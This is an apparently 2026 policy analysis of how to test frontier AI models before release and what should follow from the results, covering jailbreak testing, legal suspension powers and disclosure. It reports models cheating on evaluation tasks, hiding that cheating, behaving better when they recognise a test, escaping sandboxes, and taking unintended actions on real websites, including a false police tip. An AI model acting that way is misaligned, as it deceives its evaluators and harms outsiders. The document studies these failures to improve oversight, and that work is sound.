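Testers should start testing the safeguards once they have the first capability results, because those results show which abilities the safeguards have to block. They need the version of the model that the public or partners will get, with every filter on. Skilled attackers then spend a fixed number of hours trying to get dangerous help out of it. The useful measures are how long the first success took, how wide a range of requests the same trick works on, and how good the resulting help is compared with the best the model gives without filters.

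A test in which every attack fails is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail roughly 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Real attacks also aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak in Fable 5 within days of its launch, after thousands of hours of earlier attacks. Testers should therefore report the hours spent and the methods tried, and avoid calling a model "secure".

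They also need automated attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI published a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without a person writing them. A regime that relied only on human attackers would not test for this newer threat.

If the developer strengthens a filter during the review, testers should repeat the attacks that worked, in several altered forms, since the filter may block only the exact wording of the original attacks. They should also rerun a set of harmless requests, because a stricter filter can block more ordinary work, as Fable 5's did, and customers may press the developer to loosen it.

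Open-weight models need a different test because users can fine-tune them. Testers should fine-tune the model first, then check whether its safeguards still work. UK AISI found in October that removing dangerous data from the training sets of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the effect might not last after fine-tuning.

### Letting the developer correct facts, and only facts

The testers send the developer their draft findings along with records of the runs behind each important score. The developer has a strong reason to point out a mistake that makes its model look dangerous, but less reason to mention that a better prompt doubles the score. The testers should therefore ask directly whether the developer's staff have seen higher scores.

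The developer should reply in writing, and the testers should decide what to change and keep a list of the changes. OpenAI had more control than this over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. METR still published unflattering results. A government tester should not accept an approval requirement, since a developer can check a report for secrets without having a say in its conclusions.

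### Two tests from 2026

Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR wanted to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time.

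The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by breaking the rules or using a loophole. METR normally counts these as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. According to R&D World, discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

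METR had set its scoring rule in advance, so it could not be accused of choosing a convenient number. It still could not vouch for the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to complete it without cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) treats this as a scoring problem, but for a review regime it is more a problem of time, because testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. That is hard to do if they notice the cheating in the last week of the review period.

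In UK AISI's test of the newer Mythos Preview snapshot, the one that completed both simulated networks, the model's average progress on "The Last Ones" levelled off before the 100-million-token limit. More tokens would therefore probably have added little with the same tools, a conclusion that few other cyber results support.

The tests were limited in other ways, because the networks lacked active defenders and UK AISI's short hacking exercises were becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without a token limit, success rates would have been too high for UK AISI to reliably estimate the length of tasks the models could handle. Without harder tasks, testers can report only that a model's ability exceeds what their tests can measure.

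UK AISI doesn't always get weeks to test a model. Charnock and colleagues note that it and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that more time reduces both false positives and false negatives, because testers can debug and rerun a test that gave a strange result.

### Signs that a result is misleading

A completed task is the strongest evidence testers get. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that success conclusively shows a model has an ability, so test results set a lower bound on what it can do. This holds only if the model did the task honestly and had not seen the answer. A failure is weaker evidence. The table lists the usual problems.

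| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak elicitation** | The score is still rising at the token limit, or runs end in refusals, tool errors or early surrender | Raise the limit, repair the tools, and fine-tune the model |
| **Leaked questions** | The model does much better on old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty, or gives the answer without working towards it | Write new tasks and keep them off the developer's servers where possible |
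| **Cheating** | The model succeeds without taking the steps that the task requires | Read the records of the runs, close the loophole and repeat the task |
| **A different version** | The fingerprint of the released weights doesn't match, or the short screen gives a new score | Record the fingerprint on day 1 and rerun the screen at release |
| **Recognition of the test** | The model writes that it is in a test, or behaves differently when testers remove the clues | Make the tests more realistic, and keep watching the model in use |

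Most of these signs don't appear in a table of scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show whether better engineering would have raised it, so UK AISI increasingly studies the full record of what a model did. The record can distinguish a model that was still making progress when its tokens ran out from one that went round in circles for hours.

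Cheating takes the most staff time to find. All five models that UK AISI checked on its hacking exercises tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count only the attempts that UK AISI detected. UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, so testers can't assume that the next model will cheat either more or less often.

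Testers can't settle whether a model cheated by asking it. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. UK AISI uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also read the records. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and reading those records at half an hour each would take one person most of a working week. UK AISI warns that fast releases could leave too little time for this kind of checking. Testers should also read a random sample of the successful runs that the second model did not flag, since it misses some cheating.

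A change of version can be just as misleading, and it is much easier to catch. If a developer had submitted the first snapshot of Mythos Preview and released the second, the report would have accurately described the unreleased snapshot instead of the one people were using.

### When a model recognises the test

Models have many clues about where they are running. In April 2026 UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed test environment and tried to hide its location from the agent. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

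A model that detects it is being tested might hide an ability. Fine-tuning is the main remedy, though it has the drawbacks that Taylor's experiment revealed. Testing how a model behaves is harder, because training cannot show how it would have acted if it had believed the situation was real.

The July test gave UK AISI an unusual chance to study this because the people involved were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The team advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

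UK AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This July evidence counts against the objection that such tests exaggerate the danger because a model that sincerely takes its targets for fictional characters might leave real people alone, though that is possible in general.

Good behaviour in a test is more doubtful evidence than bad behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output also more often identified it as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

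Testers can check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test by running the same scenario with more and fewer clues that it is a test. If the model misbehaves in 2% of runs when the test is obvious and in 10% when it is well disguised, recognition accounts for much of its good behaviour. If the two rates match, better training is the more likely explanation, though the disguise may have failed. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, because models don't write down everything that affects their actions. For now, a testing regime should not treat good behaviour in tests as a substitute for monitoring after release.

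### Keeping the model away from real systems

UK AISI had deliberately given its test models internet access so that they could download the tools a real attacker would use. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In October, Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

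Live internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests, and staff now have to justify each exception, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation.

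Testers can still make a test on a closed network realistic by stocking the network with copies of the usual tools and manuals and imitations of the websites a model would use. But the imitations also give the model clues that it is being tested, and stricter isolation may make the test easier to recognise. Safety has to come first, so testers will have to accept some loss of realism and disclose it in the report.

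Testers also have to check that the network is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the model that it had no internet access, but had connected it by mistake. A simple precaution is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every batch of runs and cancel the batch if the attempt succeeds. OpenAI went further and had its strongest models look for ways out. They found several, including new paths to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, the software compartments meant to contain a program.

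Instructions to a model cannot replace a closed network. UK AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone because it had not seemed necessary. Testers should give that instruction in future, but the institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

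The person on duty should be able to stop a test without asking a manager, since an unnecessary halt loses a few hours of work at most. UK AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The Australian guidance recommends that testers rehearse the emergency shutdown and give models only short-lived passwords and keys that can be cancelled quickly.

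General security monitoring caught the July activity, but the alert came three days after the activity began on the 25th, so the delay in detecting it did more damage than any delay in halting it. UK AISI has since built monitoring that tracks each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope. Blocking matters because a model can do a lot in the minutes before a person reads an alert.

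Searching the records after testing is slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records for signs of outside access and found three incidents, but it did not find a fourth, from January, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found nothing else as serious. A network log of every outside connection would have shown much faster whether there had been outside access.

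**Prompt notice**

UK AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and told the online platform involved before publishing. It also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic notified everyone affected by the four earlier cases. But in one of the incidents it disclosed in October, a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

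A regime could require testers to warn affected people within 24 hours of finding an incident, even if they don't yet know exactly what happened. Someone who may have received harmful files needs to know that before the investigation is finished. The testers should also tell the developer and any other institute testing the same model, because that institute's runs may be going wrong in the same way.

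These rules add delay as well as expense. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Two 30-day reviews would fit into a pause of that length. If the review period keeps running while testers deal with their own problems, both models could be released without a serious cyber test, so a regime needs a second approved tester that can take over.

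## Deciding what follows from the results

Once the tests are over, someone has to decide what happens to the model. The developer can release it as planned, release it after strengthening the safeguards and passing a retest, give it to selected partners first, or hold it back. Each outcome calls for different evidence:

| Outcome | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| **Release** | The model scores below the danger line, or its safeguards withstood skilled attackers for the agreed number of hours. |
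| **Release after a fix and a retest** | The model is dangerous without safeguards, and testers broke them in a way that the developer can plausibly repair. |
| **Staged release** | The safeguards aren't good enough for the public, but defenders would gain from early access and can keep the model secure. |
| **Hold** | The model is dangerous and no available safeguard works, or it acts against the people who run it. |

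A high capability score isn't enough to decide what safeguards a model needs. Suppose one model solves 70% of the hacking exercises, and skilled attackers need 200 hours to get past its filters. Another solves 60%, but attackers get past its filters in an hour. The weaker model needs better filters because it is more dangerous to offer to the public. The stronger model would be more dangerous if stolen, so it mainly needs better protection for its weights.

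The capability score comes closest to being enough for a release decision when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The score matters less if equally capable models have been public for months, since withholding another would protect few people.

A retest of a new filter should last at least three times as long as attackers took, on average, to break the old one. If they broke the old filter once every 20 hours on average, they would have a 78% chance of finding no way through in a five-hour retest, even if the new filter were no better. In a 60-hour retest, that chance would fall to about 5%.

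A hold keeps customers from using the model, but it doesn't remove the risks of theft and internal misuse, so an order to hold a model should include conditions on security and internal use.

### Suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act

Executive Order 14409 gives no official the power to impose any of these outcomes. In the European Union, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

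The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model escaping control, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

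The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk, not to the disaster, so a public model with broken safeguards could arguably pose an imminent risk before anyone had planned an attack.

The procedure has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves the order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing. The order lasts up to 45 days.
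2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but needs a new finding every time.
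4. **Judicial review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, uses or means of access, or make it depend on particular safeguards. The Secretary could therefore require a retest, allow release only to partners, or block release completely. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

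The main weakness is the lack of early outside review. The Secretary can choose the officer who runs the hearing, and the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company that thought an order was political revenge might have to wait up to 45 days to make that argument to a judge, and a competitor could take its customers in the meantime. The bill does stop the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

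The bill also wouldn't require the Secretary to act on a verification organisation's 72-hour warning. Smaller frontier developers wouldn't have a verification organisation to give that warning, but the Secretary could suspend their models too.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, but it could still have tried to justify them on another, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners.

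### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic has made two proposals, and the later one is narrower. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" based on those tests. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay doesn't specify how to provide it.

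On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text doesn't mention Anthropic, and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated its authorship as unverified. A company spokesperson has since confirmed Anthropic's authorship, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The draft left some penalties and deadlines blank.

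The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The damage figures are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different:

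| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, when the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **When a judge is involved** | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| **Weight of the department's judgement** | The court overturns it only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | None |
| **First suspension** | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
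| **Evaluator's duty to report** | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |

The two reporting duties have different deadlines. An evaluator who discovers a serious danger in the second week of a four-week assessment would have to report it that week under the FRONTIER Act, but could wait until the assessment was over under the draft, as Bot Mutiny describes it.

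The draft is broader than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. It would count more models as frontier models because it defines them as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Act's figure.

### The critics' charge and Anthropic's reply

Critics argue that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case for stopping a model, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

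Federal judges already interpret the law without deferring to agencies, because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The draft would have more effect on technical questions, such as whether a jailbreak makes an attack likely. To answer them, a judge with no background in AI would have to choose between the department's experts and the developer's, and the developer knows its own model best.

The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He is right, but the omission may be less serious than it sounds, because the court would already be considering the risk of mass casualties or huge damage. A judge might still read the one-sided instruction as a reason to refuse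 to block the model in close cases.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said that courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical dangers, and that the standard for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He added that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model.

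Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison with workplace safety because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the government may know little about what happens inside a company beyond the reports of an evaluator chosen by that company.

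Anthropic has since moved on several points:

- **October:** Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state law, so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also said that it was probably time to reconsider the damage figures, which came from California law.
- **November:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He wrote that federal law should be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
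- **December:** Amodei said that he had not read the draft himself, and that his team had gone beyond its task and made the section on state law too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he considered the company's position on regulation unchanged.

The November essay is an early outline rather than a new bill, and its clearest changes concern state law and liability. Critics object most to the court procedure, and Cimino offered only to discuss it further.

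### How much proof a suspension needs

The right standard of proof depends on how long the suspension lasts and how bad the harm could be. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs the developer and its customers $200 million and would prevent an attack that costs $1 billion. The suspension is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 20% (200 ÷ 1,000). If the attack would cost $10 billion, the chance only has to be above 2%. A 180-day suspension costs four times as much, so these thresholds rise to 80% and 8%.

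A court that required proof that the attack was more likely than not would therefore refuse many short suspensions that were worthwhile. But evidence that justifies a 45-day suspension may not justify a six-month one. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this, since it requires only a preliminary determination for a provisional order but a written finding for a final order. However, it doesn't raise the standard for later renewals, and a third or fourth renewal should need much stronger evidence than the first order.

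The calculation also shows why the instruction in Anthropic's draft is flawed. A judge should consider the downsides of blocking a model, but they mean little until weighed against the size and likelihood of the harm the model could do.

### One model under five schemes

Suppose one of the largest developers submits a closed model for a 30-day review. By day 19, the testers have found that it completes a long simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that a single jailbreak gives users nearly all of that ability. The developer strengthens its filter, but the testers bypass the new version on day 24. The developer still plans to release the model to partners on day 31 and to the public on day 45.

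Assume that the evaluator required by each bill takes part in the review, and that officials believe one attack with the model could do more than $1 billion in damage. The schemes would then work roughly as follows:

| Scheme | What happens | Who has the model on day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **US framework of 2026** | Officials can ask the developer to wait. If it refuses, they can try export controls, as they did in June. | Partners and the public, unless the developer agrees to wait or the Commerce Department steps in |
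| **OpenAI's blueprint** | CAISI recommends a better filter. The developer decides, and publishes its response. | Whoever the developer chooses |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | The government blocks the release if it finds the risk unacceptable. | Nobody outside, if the government acts by day 30 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The evaluator refers the case by day 27, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 30. | Nobody outside, or partners only if the order allows it |
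| **Anthropic's draft bill** | The evaluator finishes on day 30 and reports by day 33. The department petitions on day 40, and the court rules on day 50. | Partners for 19 days and the public for five, until the ruling |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order would last until day 75 at the latest, and a final order could extend the suspension to about day 165. Under the draft, the first suspension would end on day 95. The dates for the petition and the ruling are guesses. The draft could also stop the model before the partners got it, but only if the evaluator finished early and the judge ruled within a day or two.

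For this model, it is probably best to release it to partners on day 31 and withhold it from the public until a new filter passes a long retest. The Secretary could set these terms in an order under the FRONTIER Act.

The result changes if the model can break into only small, poorly defended networks. Criminals might use it for 1,000 attacks that each cause $2 million in damage. The total damage would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion, so the Secretary could not suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act on that ground. The evaluator could recommend a better filter, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill leaves later regulations to determine when a developer must make the correction.

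This may be the more common case, and a power reserved for catastrophes doesn't cover it. If testers break the safeguards of a model above the dangerous-capability threshold, a regime should also have the milder power to make the developer pass a retest before general release, even if no one can prove that a catastrophe is near.

### The argument over a veto

The main argument for a veto is that a developer can ignore a test that has no consequences. A company that has spent billions on a model and expects a competitor to launch next week has a strong incentive to see the testers' worries as exaggerated. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost government contracts also push it towards caution, but they mostly come after the release. Some developers hold back a model without being ordered to, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, and a veto is meant to stop those that wouldn't.

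In June the government stopped a release without having the formal power to do so, which adds a practical argument for writing a veto into law. Mowshowitz argues that a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court would be much better than informal intervention. If governments will step in whenever they are alarmed enough, leaving the veto out of the law mostly means that they will do so without rules.

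Opponents worry most about political abuse, and Anthropic's experience gives them some evidence. Just Security found it unclear why the June order singled out Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had also declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* describes the company's lawsuit alleging violations of free speech and due process. A federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A written standard and an independent judge make such abuse harder but don't rule it out.

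Delay hurts small developers more than large ones. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who warned that pre-approval would slow deployment, raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every model, but a much weaker one against an emergency power that officials use once or twice a year.

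Errors would be common even with good tests. Suppose testers review 30 models a year, two of them too dangerous to release, and judge each model correctly 95% of the time. On average, they would correctly stop 1.9 models a year and wrongly stop 1.4 of the other 28, so about four holds in ten would be mistakes. The June order may have been a wrongful hold. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said that the kind of information Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. A high rate of wrongful holds is tolerable if each lasts a week but hard to defend if each lasts six months, so quick retests and appeals matter more than a slightly better test.

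### Constitutional and administrative limits

American law limits how Congress could write a veto over a model's release. An agency could block a release only if a statute gave it that power, and the legal doubt about the June export controls was whether any statute authorized them. Even with a clear statute, a court could set aside the agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency didn't give reasons that fit the evidence.

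The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away someone's property, but it lets the government act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize spoiled poultry and face a legal challenge afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow the same pattern, so they would probably survive a due process challenge if the danger was real and the hearing came soon.

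The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Critics cited in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* described the June controls as "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Publishing weights resembles publishing a text, so it has a better claim to protection than running a paid service, and orders against open-weight models would be harder to defend in court.

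If courts treated a release as speech, the 45 days without judicial review would be the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. Congress could address this by requiring the Secretary to ask the Washington court, within seven days of serving a provisional order, to confirm it. The Secretary could still stop a dangerous model the same day, and the developer would wait about a week for a judge instead of 45 days.

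## Publishing the results in plain language without exploit details

The people who read a test report want different things from it. A hospital manager wants to know whether to hurry the next software update, while the company that wrote the software needs to know exactly where the fault is. A criminal would like to know that too. Testers can help the manager and the company without helping the criminal by dividing their findings into three tiers:

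| Tier | Who reads it | What goes in | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public summary** | Everyone | What the model can do, how testers found out, and what they didn't test | When anyone outside the company first gets the model |
| **Restricted report** | Makers and operators of affected software, the developer, and allied testers | Flaws, repairs, and attack methods in enough detail to block them | As soon as testers confirm each finding |
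| **Classified annex** | Officials and developers' staff with security clearance | Secret attack methods and the results of classified tasks | At the end of the review |

The right tier for a finding depends on who can act on it. A finding that a model can break into small companies' networks should be public, because the people who run those networks can prepare. The name of a faulty program should stay in the restricted report until a repair exists, since only the program's maker can repair it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar mix of high-level public disclosure, redacted reports and secure audits for models that companies use only internally.

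The restricted tier can easily be too narrow. According to Tech Brew, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which they had requested themselves. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share findings outside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing for this in private because the programme excluded most of them. From the start, a testing regime should let recipients warn anyone who runs the affected software, provided they record whom they told.

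### What to publish and what to leave out

A public summary should state:

- the exact version that testers examined, and whether it is the one people will get
- the dates of access, and the number of days on which the model actually worked
- the level of access, including whether testers could switch off the safeguards or train the model further
- the risks they examined
- the result for each risk, compared with a threshold set in advance
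- the uncertainty, including whether scores were still rising when time ran out
- the changes that the developer made during the review, and whether testers checked them
- what they did not test
- who paid for the work, and whether the developer could approve or redact the report
- the reason for each redaction.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, would add to public reports any previously unreported tests of earlier versions and a timeline of who received the results and when. Unreported tests matter because a developer that commissions four evaluations and publishes only the most flattering one can mislead people even if everything it publishes is true.

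The wording should let a reader without technical training understand the danger. If the tests support it, "A person with basic computer skills could use the model to break into a small company's network" is much more useful to most people than "The model reached High cyber capability."

Four things should stay out of the summary:

- **Working attacks**, which a criminal could copy.
- **Unfixed flaws**, including the name of the product if that would show attackers where to look.
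- **Prompts that defeat safeguards**, because small changes to them may work even after a fix.
- **Reusable test questions**, which testers will need for the next model.

Testers who withhold the details of a finding can still prove later that they had it on a certain date if they publish a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text, but nobody can practically recover the text from it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for software flaws its models have found. Each entry starts with only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

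Testers could publish hashes of the classified annex and of each redacted passage in the same way. They should add a long random string to a short passage before hashing it. Without that string, an outsider could recover a redacted score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

### Coordinated disclosure when flaws outnumber repairs

Testing a model that is good at hacking will often reveal flaws in other people's software. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, allows it a fixed time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. The deadline, which has usually been 90 days, puts pressure on makers that might otherwise do nothing.

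That limit made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for months. If the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 1% a month, the chance over three months is about 3%. If AI models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%, and waiting one month is much safer than waiting three.

Two of the organisations that find the most flaws, Google's Project Zero security team and Anthropic, shortened their disclosure time limits in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains Project Zero's new policy in *Policy and Disclosure*, and Anthropic describes its own in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

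| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Old limit** | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the repair | 90 days |
| **New limit** | 90 days in total, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| **Extra wait after a repair** | None | 30 days before full technical details, down from 45 |

The two policies differ on whether serious flaws need a shorter deadline. Silvanovich thinks they don't, because severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the expected damage depends on both. A maker that can't repair everything in time must also choose what to fix first, and software companies warned Project Zero that a strict deadline could push its reports ahead of worse flaws from other sources. Anthropic's severity-based deadlines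 handle this better. A single deadline is easier to automate, though, which matters to a team that now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

They also differ on secrecy after a fix comes out. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of safety. If she is right, Anthropic's 30 days of secrecy protect people only from less capable attackers, while some defenders lack information that the best attackers already have.

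Shorter deadlines don't provide more people to make the repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws in open-source software over about a year, and maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight. Some reports were too recent to have led to a repair, and 3,225 were sent without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. Still, outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and nearly 38,000 candidate flaws were on the list.

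Installing repairs too quickly can also cause damage. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others within a week in November, suggesting that the rush to install repairs was itself breaking systems.

The pace of reporting therefore matters as much as the deadline. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair ten flaws a month, and testers send them 60 at once. When the details come out, 30 flaws are still open under a 90-day limit and 50 under a 30-day limit. If testers send ten a month instead, the volunteers can meet every 30-day deadline, but they don't hear about the last ten for five months, and an attacker may find those in the meantime.

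No schedule avoids this trade-off completely, but a testing regime can reduce the harm:

- Testers report the most dangerous flaws first and agree on a pace for the rest.
- They send a proposed repair with each report, or at least a way to switch off the faulty feature. Anthropic already does this where possible.
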